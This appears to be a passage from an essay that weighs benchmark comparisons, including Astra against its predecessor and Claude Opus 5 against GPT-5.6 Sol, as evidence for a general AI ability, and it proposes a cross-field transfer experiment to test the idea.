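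The comparison between Astra and its predecessor gives mixed evidence that one general ability improved. Astra did better on every ability test for which OpenAI reported both scores, but a company that trains on more of everything would also see this. The gains were uneven, from 0.3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, to more than 80 on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where OpenAI ran Astra on the more generous setup. The ranking of different companies' models also changes from test to test. Claude Opus 5 trails GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 (73.2 per cent against 83.0) but leads it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (52.6 against 37.3).

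Transfer between fields would be better evidence against Narayanan's view. Developers could train two copies of a model, give one extra practice in mathematics and programming only, and compare the two on law, negotiation and planning. If the extra practice helped nearly as much in those fields as in mathematics and programming, that would be good reason to speak of a general ability. If it helped little, engineers would have to build competence one field at a time, and each field's difficulty would depend on its own data and feedback.
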